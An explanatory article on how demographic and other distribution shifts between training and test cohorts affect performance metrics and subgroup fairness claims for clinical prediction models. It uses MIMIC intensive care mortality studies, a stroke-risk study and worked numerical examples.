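# Demographic shift between training and test cohorts in clinical machine learning, and what it does to subgroup fairness claims

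## Clinical prediction models, patient cohorts and subgroup fairness claims

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate a risk, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia, will return to hospital within a month, or will die in hospital. Doctors have used simple versions, such as the Apgar score for newborns, since the 1950s. Newer models use machine learning to find links between records and outcomes in data from thousands of past patients. A model can perform better for some ages, sexes or ethnic groups than for others, so researchers compare its results across these subgroups to judge whether it is fair. But the patients in that comparison may differ in age, sex and ethnic group from the patients whose records trained the model, and from those it will later serve.

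A recurring task in this literature is to predict how likely a patient is to die before leaving hospital, using what staff recorded during the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019), in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, made this one of four public benchmarks, with open code and 17 input variables such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, reported that several dozen other teams had reused the benchmark.

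### Where the patient records come from

Most of this work draws on a few databases that outside researchers can obtain. The best known is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, which a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiles from the records of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. MIMIC-III covers intensive care between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, which starts in 2008 and in its current version runs to about 2022. *M3*, a paper on software for querying the data, reports that MIMIC-IV covers 364,627 people and 94,458 intensive care stays. The two releases share some patients, so finding the same result in both is weaker confirmation than it may seem. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns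 in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) deals with this overlap by counting only stays after the MIMIC-III period as MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-CXR holds chest X-rays from the same hospital.

Researchers use three other collections mainly for comparison. The eICU database holds intensive care stays from 208 US hospitals that took part in a Philips telehealth programme in 2014 and 2015. STARR is Stanford's repository of its own hospital records, and its intensive care patients are younger and more ethnically mixed than Boston's. CheXpert, also from Stanford, is a large set of chest X-rays that is usually compared with MIMIC-CXR.

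Most clinical papers that use open intensive care databases use MIMIC. In *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025) found 1,307 such papers up to August 2022. Of these, 905 used MIMIC-III, 197 used MIMIC-IV and 196 used eICU, with some using more than one. Use has grown since then. In *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues (2026) counted 1,150 research articles on MIMIC-IV alone from 2021 to 2024, 46% of which had the word "mortality" in the title. PhysioNet, which distributes the data, reports on its *MIMIC-IV (v0.4)* page that 51,642 registered users viewed some version of MIMIC-IV between March 2022 and July 2026. Views are a loose measure, since many of those people will never have published anything.

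This concentration is mostly due to access. Hospital data are expensive to assemble and legally difficult to share, whereas researchers in most countries can use MIMIC for free after applying, completing a course on research with human subjects and signing a data use agreement. According to PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026), the platform has since July 2025 closed certain controlled-access datasets to users in China, Russia and four other countries to comply with a US rule on sensitive personal data. Easy access matters because, as the health economist Ziad Obermeyer says in Foehringer Merchant's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, the bottleneck in research is often "friction" rather than ideas or talent. MIMIC also came early, and once a public benchmark existed, using the same data was the easiest way to compare a new method with older ones. As a result,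 much of what researchers believe about these models, including about their fairness, rests on data from people who fell seriously ill in one part of Boston.

### Building the model

Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, built a model for the 48-hour task from MIMIC-IV and documented each step. They began with the first intensive care stays of 65,366 adults and kept the 31,142 stays that lasted at least 48 hours. The model makes its prediction at hour 48, so it cannot be used for patients who have already died or left intensive care, but this rule excludes more than half of the patients. Of those excluded, 31,292 left intensive care early and survived, 1,994 died there within the 48 hours, and 926 left early and died later in the hospital. Mortality among the remaining patients was 13.4%,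 so roughly four in ten of all the deaths fall outside the cohort. The authors therefore define their target population, the patients to whom their results are meant to apply, as people still in intensive care 48 hours after their first admission to it, and say that the model is not intended for anyone else.

Uddin and colleagues then divided the stays by period. They used 14,172 stays from 2008 to 2016 for training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until the risks it computes are close to the patients' actual outcomes. They used another 3,037 for tuning, for instance to decide when to stop training. Together these stays make up the development cohort. They kept the remaining 3,038 stays from those years out of both steps. Testing the finished model on these stays is internal validation, because they come from the same hospital. (Machine learning researchers often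 call the tuning patients the "validation set", which regularly causes confusion.) Uddin and colleagues also tested the model on two later groups of Boston patients, from 2017–2019 and 2020–2022. For external validation, they applied it without retraining to 54,696 stays in 205 of the eICU hospitals.

A model's inputs need to be chosen as carefully as its patients. An earlier version of this model used the total length of the intensive care stay as an input, which is unknown at hour 48 and tends to be longer for patients who die. The authors found the error in an audit and withdrew the results.

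A clinical prediction model outputs a probability, and staff need a threshold before they can act on it. One convention is to flag every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 0.5. Another is to flag a fixed share, such as the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, which makes sense when a ward can give extra attention to only a limited number.

### Measuring performance

Röösli and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark model and tested it on MIMIC-III stays that it had not seen in training, with a threshold of 0.5. In that evaluation cohort 11.56% of stays ended in death. Scaled to 10,000 stays, their published rates give this table:

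| | Died in hospital | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 295 | 186 | 481 |
| Not flagged | 861 | 8,658 | 9,519 |
| Total | 1,156 | 8,844 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag, here 861 of 1,156, or 74.5%. The sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the remaining 25.5%. The false positive rate is the share of survivors whom the model flags, here 186 of 8,844, or 2.1%. Each of these two error rates is calculated from a single column. The positive predictive value is calculated from a row. Of the 481 flagged patients, 295 died, or about 61%. It therefore depends on the cohort's death rate as well as on how the model classifies patients.

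Overall accuracy is 89.5%, which sounds good until one notices that a rule of never flagging anybody would reach 88.4%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so it does not depend on a decision threshold. If two patients who died scored 0.60 and 0.25, and three survivors scored 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, the patient who died has the higher score in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 would catch one death with no false alarms, and a threshold of 0.2 would catch both with one false alarm, but the AUROC is 0.83 either way. The rebuilt benchmark model had an AUROC of 0.861 but missed three in four deaths. Kallout and colleagues found that 73.4% of the prediction studies in their review reported the AUROC,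 with a median of 0.84, while only about a quarter reported sensitivity or specificity.

In a well-calibrated model, 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. A quick check is to compare the mean predicted risk with the share of patients who had the outcome. In Boston, the rebuilt model predicted a mean risk of 10.4% and 11.6% of patients died, while at Stanford it predicted 7.0% and 10.2% died.

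A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Uddin and colleagues trained on batches that held about as many deaths as survivors, a common remedy when deaths are rare, and the raw probabilities were far too high. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), where lower is better. The raw model scored 0.174 on the eICU patients, worse than the 0.105 from giving every patient the average risk. Rescaling the probabilities with a correction fitted on Boston patients lowered the score to 0.088. The rescaled predictions were still too extreme for the new hospitals, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

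The AUROC also fell in external validation, from 0.878 on the internal test to 0.809 in the eICU hospitals. Flagging the riskiest 10% of stays caught 44–50% of deaths in the Boston test sets, and 62–67% of the flagged patients died. In eICU, this caught 40% of deaths, and 48% of the flagged patients died.

### Fairness criteria

All these measures can be calculated separately for each subgroup, a set of patients who share a recorded characteristic such as age band, sex or ethnic group. The fairness gap is the difference between subgroups in a chosen measure. Under a fairness criterion, a particular gap should be zero.

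Equalized odds requires equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates, so P(flagged | died, subgroup) and P(flagged | survived, subgroup) must each be the same for every subgroup. Equal calibration requires a given score to mean the same risk in every subgroup, so among patients with a score of 20%, 20% should die in each subgroup. Equal positive prediction rates, also known as demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each subgroup, regardless of outcome. Positive predictive value is a different measure, despite the similar name.

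In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 younger patients die, and a model flags 150, of whom 60 die. Among 1,000 older patients, 200 die, and the model flags 200, of whom 120 die. The false negative rate is 40% in both groups and the false positive rate is 10% in both (90 of 900 and 80 of 800), so the model satisfies equalized odds. It does not have equal positive prediction rates, because it flags 15% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones. Checking calibration would require the individual scores.

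Few clinicians would object to the unequal flagging here, given that older patients died twice as often. The case for demographic parity is stronger where being flagged brings something that every group should get equally. Röösli and colleagues also mention anti-classification, a family of definitions that forbids the model to use the characteristic as an input. When prevalence, the share of patients with the outcome, differs between subgroups, the criteria generally cannot all hold at once, so someone has to choose among them.

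### What a subgroup fairness claim asserts

A complete subgroup fairness claim specifies a measure, the subgroups, a population and, unless the measure doesn't need one (as with AUROC), a threshold. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) report enough detail for such a claim in *Beyond Demographic Balance*. They trained a mortality model on MIMIC-IV, adjusted it with a sample that held equal numbers from each combination of ethnic group, sex and insurance, and tested it on 4,400 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess. At a threshold of 0.5, the adjusted model missed 19.5% of deaths among Black patients and 25.3% among White patients. The test sample included only 41 deaths among Black patients, so chance could easily account for the gap.

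Whether a model appears fair can depend on the measure used. Röösli and colleagues compared AUROCs for a different model, using older records from the same hospital, and found that predictions were worse for Black patients than for White patients. The two results don't conflict, but "the model is biased against Black patients" would describe only one of them. Al Noman and colleagues saw a sharper reversal within one study when they tried reweighting, which makes some training patients count more than others. Reweighting pushed false positive rates close to zero in every subgroup, which looks like near-perfect equality, but across ethnic groups the typical share of deaths that the model caught fell from roughly 70–96% to between 15% and 45%.

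The choice of subgroups also matters. The false positive rate was 20.6% for White patients as a whole, but it ranged from 15.3% to 23.0% across four large subgroups of White patients defined by sex and insurance type.

The same threshold can flag very different shares of patients in different studies. Röösli and colleagues and Al Noman and colleagues both used 0.5 on patients from the same hospital. The first model flagged 2.1% of survivors, while the second, before any adjustment, flagged between 23% and 31%, depending on their insurance. What a score of 0.5 means depends on how the developers trained and calibrated the model, so reporting the share of patients flagged alongside the threshold makes studies easier to compare.

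A subgroup fairness claim also depends on the population, which is easy to leave out because the data seem to supply it. In the Boston records, Röösli and colleagues found clearly worse predictions for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with very low incomes, than for privately insured patients with almost the same mortality. When they ran the same model on Stanford's patients, they found no meaningful difference between the insurance groups, although a gap returned once they retrained the model there. In their discussion, they nonetheless describe Black and socioeconomically vulnerable patients as "at higher risk of inaccurate predictions by the model under study", without naming a hospital or period. The finding held at both hospitals for Black patients, but for Medicaid patients the original model showed it only in Boston.

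The subtitle of Al Noman and colleagues' paper names a database, which identifies the evaluation cohort (the patients on whom they tested the model) but not the population to which the conclusion applies. Uddin and colleagues define their target population exactly, but they did not repeat their earlier subgroup analyses for the revised model. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of ten studies on a children's database, found none that reported performance by demographic subgroup.

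The rates measured in an evaluation cohort are enough to judge a fairness claim about that cohort, apart from chance variation. Extending the claim to next year's patients, or to another hospital's, also requires assuming that each subgroup's results would stay the same among people with a different mix of ages, sexes, ethnic groups and illnesses.

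## What demographic shift is and what it changes by itself

Demographic shift is a difference between two cohorts in the proportions of their subgroups. For example, Black patients might make up 10% of the development cohort and 50% of the evaluation cohort. The share of women or of people over 80 can differ in the same way. In the usual notation, A is a patient's subgroup, X is the model's inputs, such as heart rate and blood tests, and Y is the outcome (1 if the patient died, 0 if not). P(A) is the share of patients in each subgroup, so demographic shift is a change in P(A) between cohorts. A vertical bar means "among", so P(Y = 1 | A = women) is the death rate among women.

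Researchers define the term differently. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, apply it whenever P(A) differs, whatever happens to the rest of the data. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, reserve it for cases in which P(X, Y | A) stays the same. This much stronger condition requires women at the new hospital to have the same joint distribution of heart rates, blood results and deaths as women at the old one, and likewise for men, so that only the proportions of women and men differ. A clearer name for this case is pure demographic shift. The guarantees about fairness gaps apply only to the pure case, and a table of patient characteristics showing a different ethnic mix does not establish that the shift is pure.

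### Other ways in which cohorts differ

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the risk for any given input stays the same. For example, a hospital that takes many emergency transfers sees more patients with low blood pressure, but a patient with a given set of readings is as likely to die there as anywhere else. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) distinguish differences in the patients from differences in the measurements, such as those caused by a new scanner. Their term "population shift" is broader than demographic shift because it includes diet, habits and genetics as well as age, sex and ethnicity.

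Prevalence shift is a difference between the training and test cohorts in the share of patients who have the outcome. It can affect only one subgroup. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives the example of a new contraceptive pill that changes how common a disease is among women but not among men. Developers also create prevalence shift on purpose, as Uddin and colleagues did when they trained on batches with about as many deaths as survivors.

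The overall prevalence can change without any subgroup's prevalence changing. If 10% of group A and 20% of group B die, a cohort that is 90% A and 10% B has a death rate of 11%, while an evenly split cohort has a death rate of 15%, even though the death rate within each group is the same. Detecting a change in prevalence within subgroups therefore requires comparing death rates subgroup by subgroup.

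Annotation shift is a difference in how people or software label the outcome. Castro and colleagues mention health centres that use different grading scales, and labelling done by senior radiologists in one place and by trainees in another. It can also arise between subgroups in one hospital. In an example from *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less reliably in some languages than in others. Prevalence shift and annotation shift can look identical in the records. If doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria that fit women better, more women will have the diagnosis on file, whether or not more women are ill.

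In a compound shift, several of these things change at once, and Barrainkua and colleagues say that most real shifts are compound. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes an example in which a model built at Duke University was tested on patients from Emory University, who were younger and more often Black, and on a collection from the company iCAD, whose patients were older. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in the iCAD data. The two benign masses in the iCAD data are too few to estimate a false positive rate for those patients as a whole, let alone compare it between subgroups.

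### A diagram of what differs between cohorts

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) represents these differences with a causal diagram. A, X and Y are points, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the second. Age and sex affect both people's measurements and which illnesses they get, so arrows run from A to X and from A to Y. The diagram also includes an environment variable, S, which marks the patient's cohort. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's distribution, given its direct causes, may differ between the cohorts. Without such an arrow, that distribution is the same in both.

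An arrow from S to A is demographic shift, and an arrow from S to X is covariate shift (in a slightly broader sense than above, since it includes a change of camera). An arrow from S to Y is "label shift", which covers both prevalence and annotation shift. With several arrows, the shift is compound. An arrow means that a variable's distribution given its direct causes changes. If the new hospital has a higher death rate only because its patients are older, the diagram needs an arrow from S to A but none from S to Y, because the death rate at each age is the same.

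In much of diagnosis, Y causes X because the disease produces the findings, while in much of risk prediction, X causes Y because the inputs are risk factors that help bring about the outcome. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have been different if the image had been edited. Editing the image could change a radiologist's reading, so the image causes that label, but it could not change a biopsy result.

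Schrouff and colleagues then list conditions, mostly from earlier work, under which certain quantities are the same in both cohorts. V denotes the model's inputs, which may be X alone or X together with A.

- The error at given values of the inputs stays the same if Y is independent of S given V. In other words, patients with identical inputs face the same risk in both cohorts.
- The demographic parity gap (the difference in the share of patients flagged) stays the same if V is independent of S given A. Within each subgroup, the inputs then have the same distribution in both cohorts.
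- The equalized odds gap stays the same if V is independent of S given Y and A. The inputs of, say, the women who died then have the same distribution in both cohorts, and so do those of the women who survived.

Applying the last two conditions to a diagram with a single arrow from S gives the following results for a fixed model and threshold:

| Where S points | Share flagged in each subgroup | Error rates in each subgroup |
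|---|---|---|
| A (demographic shift) | Same | Same |
| X (covariate shift) | Can change | Can change |
| Y, where Y causes X (typical of diagnosis) | Can change | Same |
| Y, where X causes Y (typical of risk prediction) | Same | Can change |

Asiaee and Aryan study the third row in detail. They assume that P(X | Y, A) stays the same, so patients with the disease look as they did before and there are simply more or fewer of them. The share of a subgroup that the model flags is

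prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

A model might detect 60% of cases and falsely flag 10% of patients without the condition, in both younger and older patients. If prevalence is 10% among younger patients and 20% among older patients, it flags 15% of the younger group and 20% of the older group. If prevalence among older patients then rises to 40%, it flags 30% of them, so the demographic parity gap grows from 5 points to 15. The positive predictive value rises from 60% to 80% among older patients and stays at 40% among younger patients. Error rates remain equal in the two groups. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model that does better than chance cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after prevalence changes unless the changes in the two subgroups offset each other. Their results still hold if the subgroup proportions change at the same time.

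The assumption that sensitivity stays constant is doubtful when prevalence rises because doctors have started to diagnose milder cases. These are harder to detect, so sensitivity would fall.

The last row of the table is consistent with annotation shift. Suppose a model catches 80 of 100 real cases in each of two subgroups. In one subgroup, labelling software also marks 25 healthy patients as cases, and the model had flagged 5 of them. That subgroup's recorded sensitivity falls from 80% to 68% (85 of 125), which creates a 12-point gap between the subgroups even though no patient's score has changed.

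### Why a pure demographic shift leaves every gap unchanged

Keep the model f and the threshold t fixed. The false negative rate in subgroup a is

P(f(X) < t | Y = 1, A = a) = P(f(X) < t and Y = 1 | A = a) / P(Y = 1 | A = a).

The numerator and denominator both describe patients within subgroup a, so they depend on P(X, Y | A = a), which a pure demographic shift does not change. They do not depend on the subgroup's share of the cohort, P(A = a). This holds even if the model uses A as an input, because A has the same value for everyone in the subgroup. The same argument applies to each subgroup's false positive rate, AUROC, positive predictive value, share flagged and calibration. Since none of these figures changes, the differences between subgroups do not change either.

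The overall figures do change, because they are averages weighted by the subgroup shares:

overall sensitivity = sum over subgroups of P(A = a | Y = 1) × sensitivity in a.

The weights are each subgroup's share of the deaths. If prevalence is the same in both groups, these equal the shares of patients, and a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B gives:

| Mix (A/B) | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Gap | Overall sensitivity |
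|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 50/50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Overall sensitivity changes more when prevalence differs between the groups. If 10% of group A and 20% of group B die, overall sensitivity is 0.76 in one cohort and 0.67 in the other, because group B makes up a larger share of the deaths than of the patients.

With two groups, the change in the overall figure is the change in group B's weight times the gap, here 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. A hospital with fewer patients from group B would therefore report a better overall sensitivity even though the model worked no better for any patient. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) generalizes this to any number of groups, where the effect depends on the size of the shift, the spread of the groups' error rates, and whether the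 shift is towards groups with higher or lower error.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) uses the same relation to define unfairness as how fast a model's rates change as the mix of groups changes. By this definition, a model is fair if its overall rates do not depend on the mix. In the example, overall sensitivity falls by 0.02 for every 10 percentage points of weight that move from A to B, a slope equal in size to the 0.20 gap in sensitivity between the two groups.

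Studies should report results for each subgroup. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, note that demographic differences between training and test data can make overall figures too high or too low. They add that separate figures for each group would often avoid the problem but are not common practice. Studies should also compare subgroups with each other. Some analysts instead compare each subgroup with the whole cohort, and that difference depends on the demographic mix. Group B's sensitivity is 18 points below the overall figure in the 90/10 cohort and 10 points below it in the 50/50 cohort, though group B's own sensitivity is the same in both.

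### How the verdict can still change

The result assumes that the model, the threshold and the patients within each subgroup all stay the same. In practice, at least one of them often changes.

Developers may retrain the model on the new cohort. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) points out that standard training optimises for the mix of patients in the training data and gives less weight to a minority, so a different mix produces a different model with different error rates. The patients within a subgroup may also differ between cohorts. Women at one hospital, for example, may be ten years older on average than women at another. Other shifts may also accompany the demographic one, as they did with the breast masses.

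The demographic mix can change whether a study detects a gap, even when the true gap is constant, because estimates based on fewer patients vary more by chance. Suppose the sensitivities are again 0.80 and 0.60, in a cohort with 200 deaths. At a 90/10 mix, only 20 of the deaths are in group B, and the 95% margin of error around the 20-point gap is about ±22 points. At 50/50 it is about ±12 points. A study with the 90/10 mix would probably report no significant difference, and one with the 50/50 mix would probably report a clear one.

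Finally, changing the threshold can make an apparently fair model unfair, even if the patients and scores stay the same.

### A threshold chosen on the whole cohort

Hospitals often choose a threshold by a rule that applies to all patients together, such as a limit on false alarms. Uddin and colleagues used another such rule, flagging the riskiest 10% of stays. Applying the same rule to a cohort with a different demographic mix can change the threshold.

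Suppose that a model gives each patient a low, medium or high score, distributed as follows:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, died | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Group A, survived | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Group B, died | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Group B, survived | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The hospital wants to flag as many score levels as it can, starting from the top, without flagging more than 25% of all survivors. In the first cohort, 90% of survivors belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the hospital flags medium and high scores, it flags 20% of the survivors in A and 50% of those in B, which is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23% overall. This is within the limit, so it flags both levels. It misses only the deaths with low scores, which are 20% of deaths in each group.

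In the second cohort, survivors are split evenly between the two groups. Flagging medium and high scores would now flag 35% of survivors, so the hospital can flag only high scores, which 15% of survivors have. It then misses 30% of deaths in group A and 60% in group B.

| Survivors (A/B) | Levels flagged | Deaths missed in A | Deaths missed in B | Gap in missed deaths | Gap in false positive rate |
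|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | Medium and high | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 30 points |
| 50/50 | High | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 10 points |

Within each group, the patients and their scores are identical in the two cohorts. The change comes entirely from the threshold, which moves once group B makes up more than a sixth of the survivors. With finely graded scores, the threshold would move gradually instead of jumping, but the gap would still depend on the mix of groups.

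The false positive gap, meanwhile, narrows. In the first cohort, the model raises false alarms for 50% of survivors in group B and 20% in group A, so it never satisfied equalized odds. A researcher would conclude that the model became unfair to group B or that it became fairer, depending on whether they looked only at missed deaths or only at false alarms. The AUROC is 0.83 in group A and 0.67 in group B at any mix, so the model always ranked patients in group B less well. At the first threshold, this did not show up in missed deaths, the measure that most people would check.

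If the hospital chose a separate threshold for each group, the results within each group would not depend on the mix, but they would still differ between groups. With a limit of flagging 25% of survivors in each group, it would flag medium and high scores in group A but only high scores in group B, and it would miss 20% of deaths in A and 60% in B. To learn whether a demographic shift matters, it is simplest to keep the original threshold in the new cohort and report any re-chosen threshold as a separate analysis.

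### A split of US states by ethnic mix

In *FairSelect* (2026), Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian deliberately created a demographic shift. They used records from All of Us, a US research programme, to predict which patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, would have a stroke within two years. The development cohort was 8,777 patients from Wisconsin, Minnesota, Arizona, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Texas, of whom 9.22% were Black. The evaluation cohort was 2,383 patients from Florida, Michigan, Georgia, Illinois and Alabama, of whom 28.49% were Black. All other patients in both cohorts were White.

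The design follows an earlier study, *Fair prediction of 2-year stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Gao, Mar and colleagues, 2024), which also used a test set with a larger proportion of Black patients to check fairness. A larger proportion makes the estimates for Black patients more precise. At the development cohort's proportions, the evaluation cohort would have had about 220 Black patients instead of 679.

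The cohorts had the same mean age, 67.5, and nearly the same proportion of men, 53% in one and 52% in the other. But 7.11% of the development cohort had a stroke, against 14.81% of the evaluation cohort. The change in ethnic mix can explain only a little of this difference. A review, *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, cites a US study in which Black patients with atrial fibrillation had 1.5 to 2 times the stroke risk of White patients. *Sex and racial differences in cardiovascular disease risk* gives a ratio of 1.44 for ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. Even at a ratio of 2, the change in mix would raise the stroke rate only from 7.1% to about 8.4%. To account for the whole difference, the two-year risk would have to be about 43% for Black patients and 3.4% for White patients.

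So something besides P(A) changed. The development cohort entered the study in 2018 and 2019, and the evaluation cohort in 2020 and 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The states may also differ in how ill their patients were or how completely their hospitals recorded strokes. Because this is a compound shift, the result for pure demographic shift does not apply.

Souligne and colleagues trained seven kinds of model and measured the equalized odds gap across subgroups defined by race and sex. Three models that combine many decision trees had almost the same AUROC (0.824 to 0.826), but their gaps were 0.063 for a random forest, 0.360 for LightGBM and 0.500 for XGBoost. A single decision tree had the largest possible gap, 1.000. That would mean an error rate of 0% in one subgroup and 100% in another, which is hard to believe unless a subgroup contained very few cases.

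They then tried twelve techniques for reducing the gaps, singly and in combination. On synthetic data with known biases, the techniques lowered the equalized odds gap by an average of 0.018 when used singly and 0.033 when combined. On the stroke data, single techniques reduced the gap in only 22.3% of runs, and on average it grew by 0.072. Combined techniques reduced it in 26.2% of runs, and on average it grew by 0.163.

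Some combinations did well. Reweighting the training patients and averaging several models trained on balanced samples cut the random forest's gap from 0.063 to 0.014, while its AUROC fell only from 0.824 to 0.813. But the authors picked the best results from many runs, so luck probably accounts for part of the improvement. At least one reported gain is also inconsistent: the paper says a support vector machine's gap fell by 0.362 to 0.138, but gives its gap before any correction as 0.174.

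Schrouff and colleagues conclude that corrections made on development data provably carry over to a new cohort mostly when the shift is demographic. The poor record of these techniques is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't confirm it, because Souligne and colleagues report one set of gaps per model and don't compare the two groups of states. The techniques might have failed just as often on new patients from Wisconsin or Texas. Finding out would require running the same models, with the same thresholds, on held-out patients from the development states and reporting the rates of missed strokes and false alarms by race and sex for both groups of states. If only the ethnic mix had changed, the two sets of rates would agree, apart from chance.

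## Why an accurate model can have unequal error rates

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when a model misses more deaths in one subgroup than in another, the gap would often remain even if its developers had good data on enough patients from both. A disaggregated evaluation reports results separately for each subgroup, and is the usual way to check a clinical model for fairness. Even the best possible model, trained on unlimited data from exactly the right patients, generally has different error rates across subgroups, because risk is distributed differently within each one.

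### The argument and its premises

The best possible model, called the Bayes-optimal predictor, gives each patient the true frequency of the outcome among all patients with the same recorded data, f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). It still makes errors. Of 100 patients whose records all indicate a 30% risk of death, about 30 will die, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the other 70.

The argument has four further premises:

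- The patients in the data represent the target population, and the recorded outcome is the one that matters.
- Predicting as accurately as possible for every subgroup serves the fairness goal.
- The subgroups differ in age, illness or living conditions, so their members' true risks have different distributions.
- Error rates are averages over a subgroup's patients, so they depend on how many patients sit at each level of risk.

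If these conditions hold, a gap in error rates is not by itself evidence that the model is faulty. A developer can also make error rates equal by worsening predictions for one subgroup, so equal rates are not evidence of a good model.

Suppose every patient's true risk of dying is either 10% or 30%, the model predicts each patient's risk correctly, and staff flag every patient whose risk is 30%. Group 1 has 500 patients at each risk level. Group 2 has 800 patients at 10% and 200 at 30%.

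| | Group 1 (50/50) | Group 2 (80/20) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Deaths missed | 50 | 80 |
| Survivors flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Survivors not flagged | 450 | 720 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 16% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and patients with the same risk get the same treatment regardless of group. Yet it misses 57% of deaths in group 2 and only 25% in group 1, because most deaths in group 2 occur among its many low-risk patients, who would not be flagged.

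Now suppose that the hospital across town uses the same model and threshold, but its group 2 patients have a different mix of risks:

| Group 2's split (10% risk / 30% risk) | Death rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Sensitivity compared with group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 14% | 43% | 16% | 32 points lower |
| 50/50 | 20% | 75% | 44% | Equal |
| 20/80 | 26% | 92% | 76% | 17 points higher |

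An auditor looking at missed deaths would find the model biased against group 2 in the first row and against group 1 in the last. The guarantee for pure demographic shift does not apply here, because the patients within a subgroup have changed.

Closing the gap would require treating patients with the same risk differently. To raise group 2's sensitivity from 43% to 75%, staff would have to flag 450 of its patients with a 10% risk, while leaving group 1's patients with that risk unflagged. Group 2's false positive rate would rise to 63%. Staff could instead leave 214 of group 1's patients with a 30% risk unflagged. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make this objection to equal error rates, arguing that enforcing them can harm members of every group. They would usually prefer one threshold for everybody, applied to the most accurate risk estimates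 available. Researchers on discrimination call the underlying statistical effect infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the effect could make a standard test for bias misleading.

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) found a similar tradeoff in clinical data. They trained neural networks on records from Stanford, MIMIC-III and a US insurance database, covering 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. They added penalties that grew when the distribution of predictions differed between subgroups. These usually narrowed the gap they targeted, but almost always made predictions worse within the subgroups. In one case, a penalty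 meant to equalise the scores of men and women who returned to hospital widened the difference instead.

### Which criteria the best model satisfies

Whether the best model meets a given fairness criterion depends on how the subgroups differ. Pfohl and colleagues use the vocabulary of shifts between cohorts, but apply it to differences between subgroups within one cohort:

- Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs differs, as in the two-risk example.
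- Under outcome shift, the inputs have the same distribution in each subgroup, but the same inputs carry different risks because of some unrecorded factor.
- Under label shift, one subgroup has more of the disease, but the disease produces the same findings in everyone.
- Under presentation shift, the disease is equally common in each subgroup but produces different findings.

The table shows which criteria the best model always meets in each case, without and with the subgroup as an input. "No" means that the model can fail the criterion.

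| Difference between subgroups | A score means the same risk in each: without | with | Equalized odds at every threshold: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

When the subgroup is an input, the best model returns the true frequency for each subgroup, so a given score means the same risk in every subgroup. A model without that input has to average across subgroups. If a set of readings carries a 10% risk for men and a 20% risk for women, and equally many of each have those readings, the model gives them all 15%.

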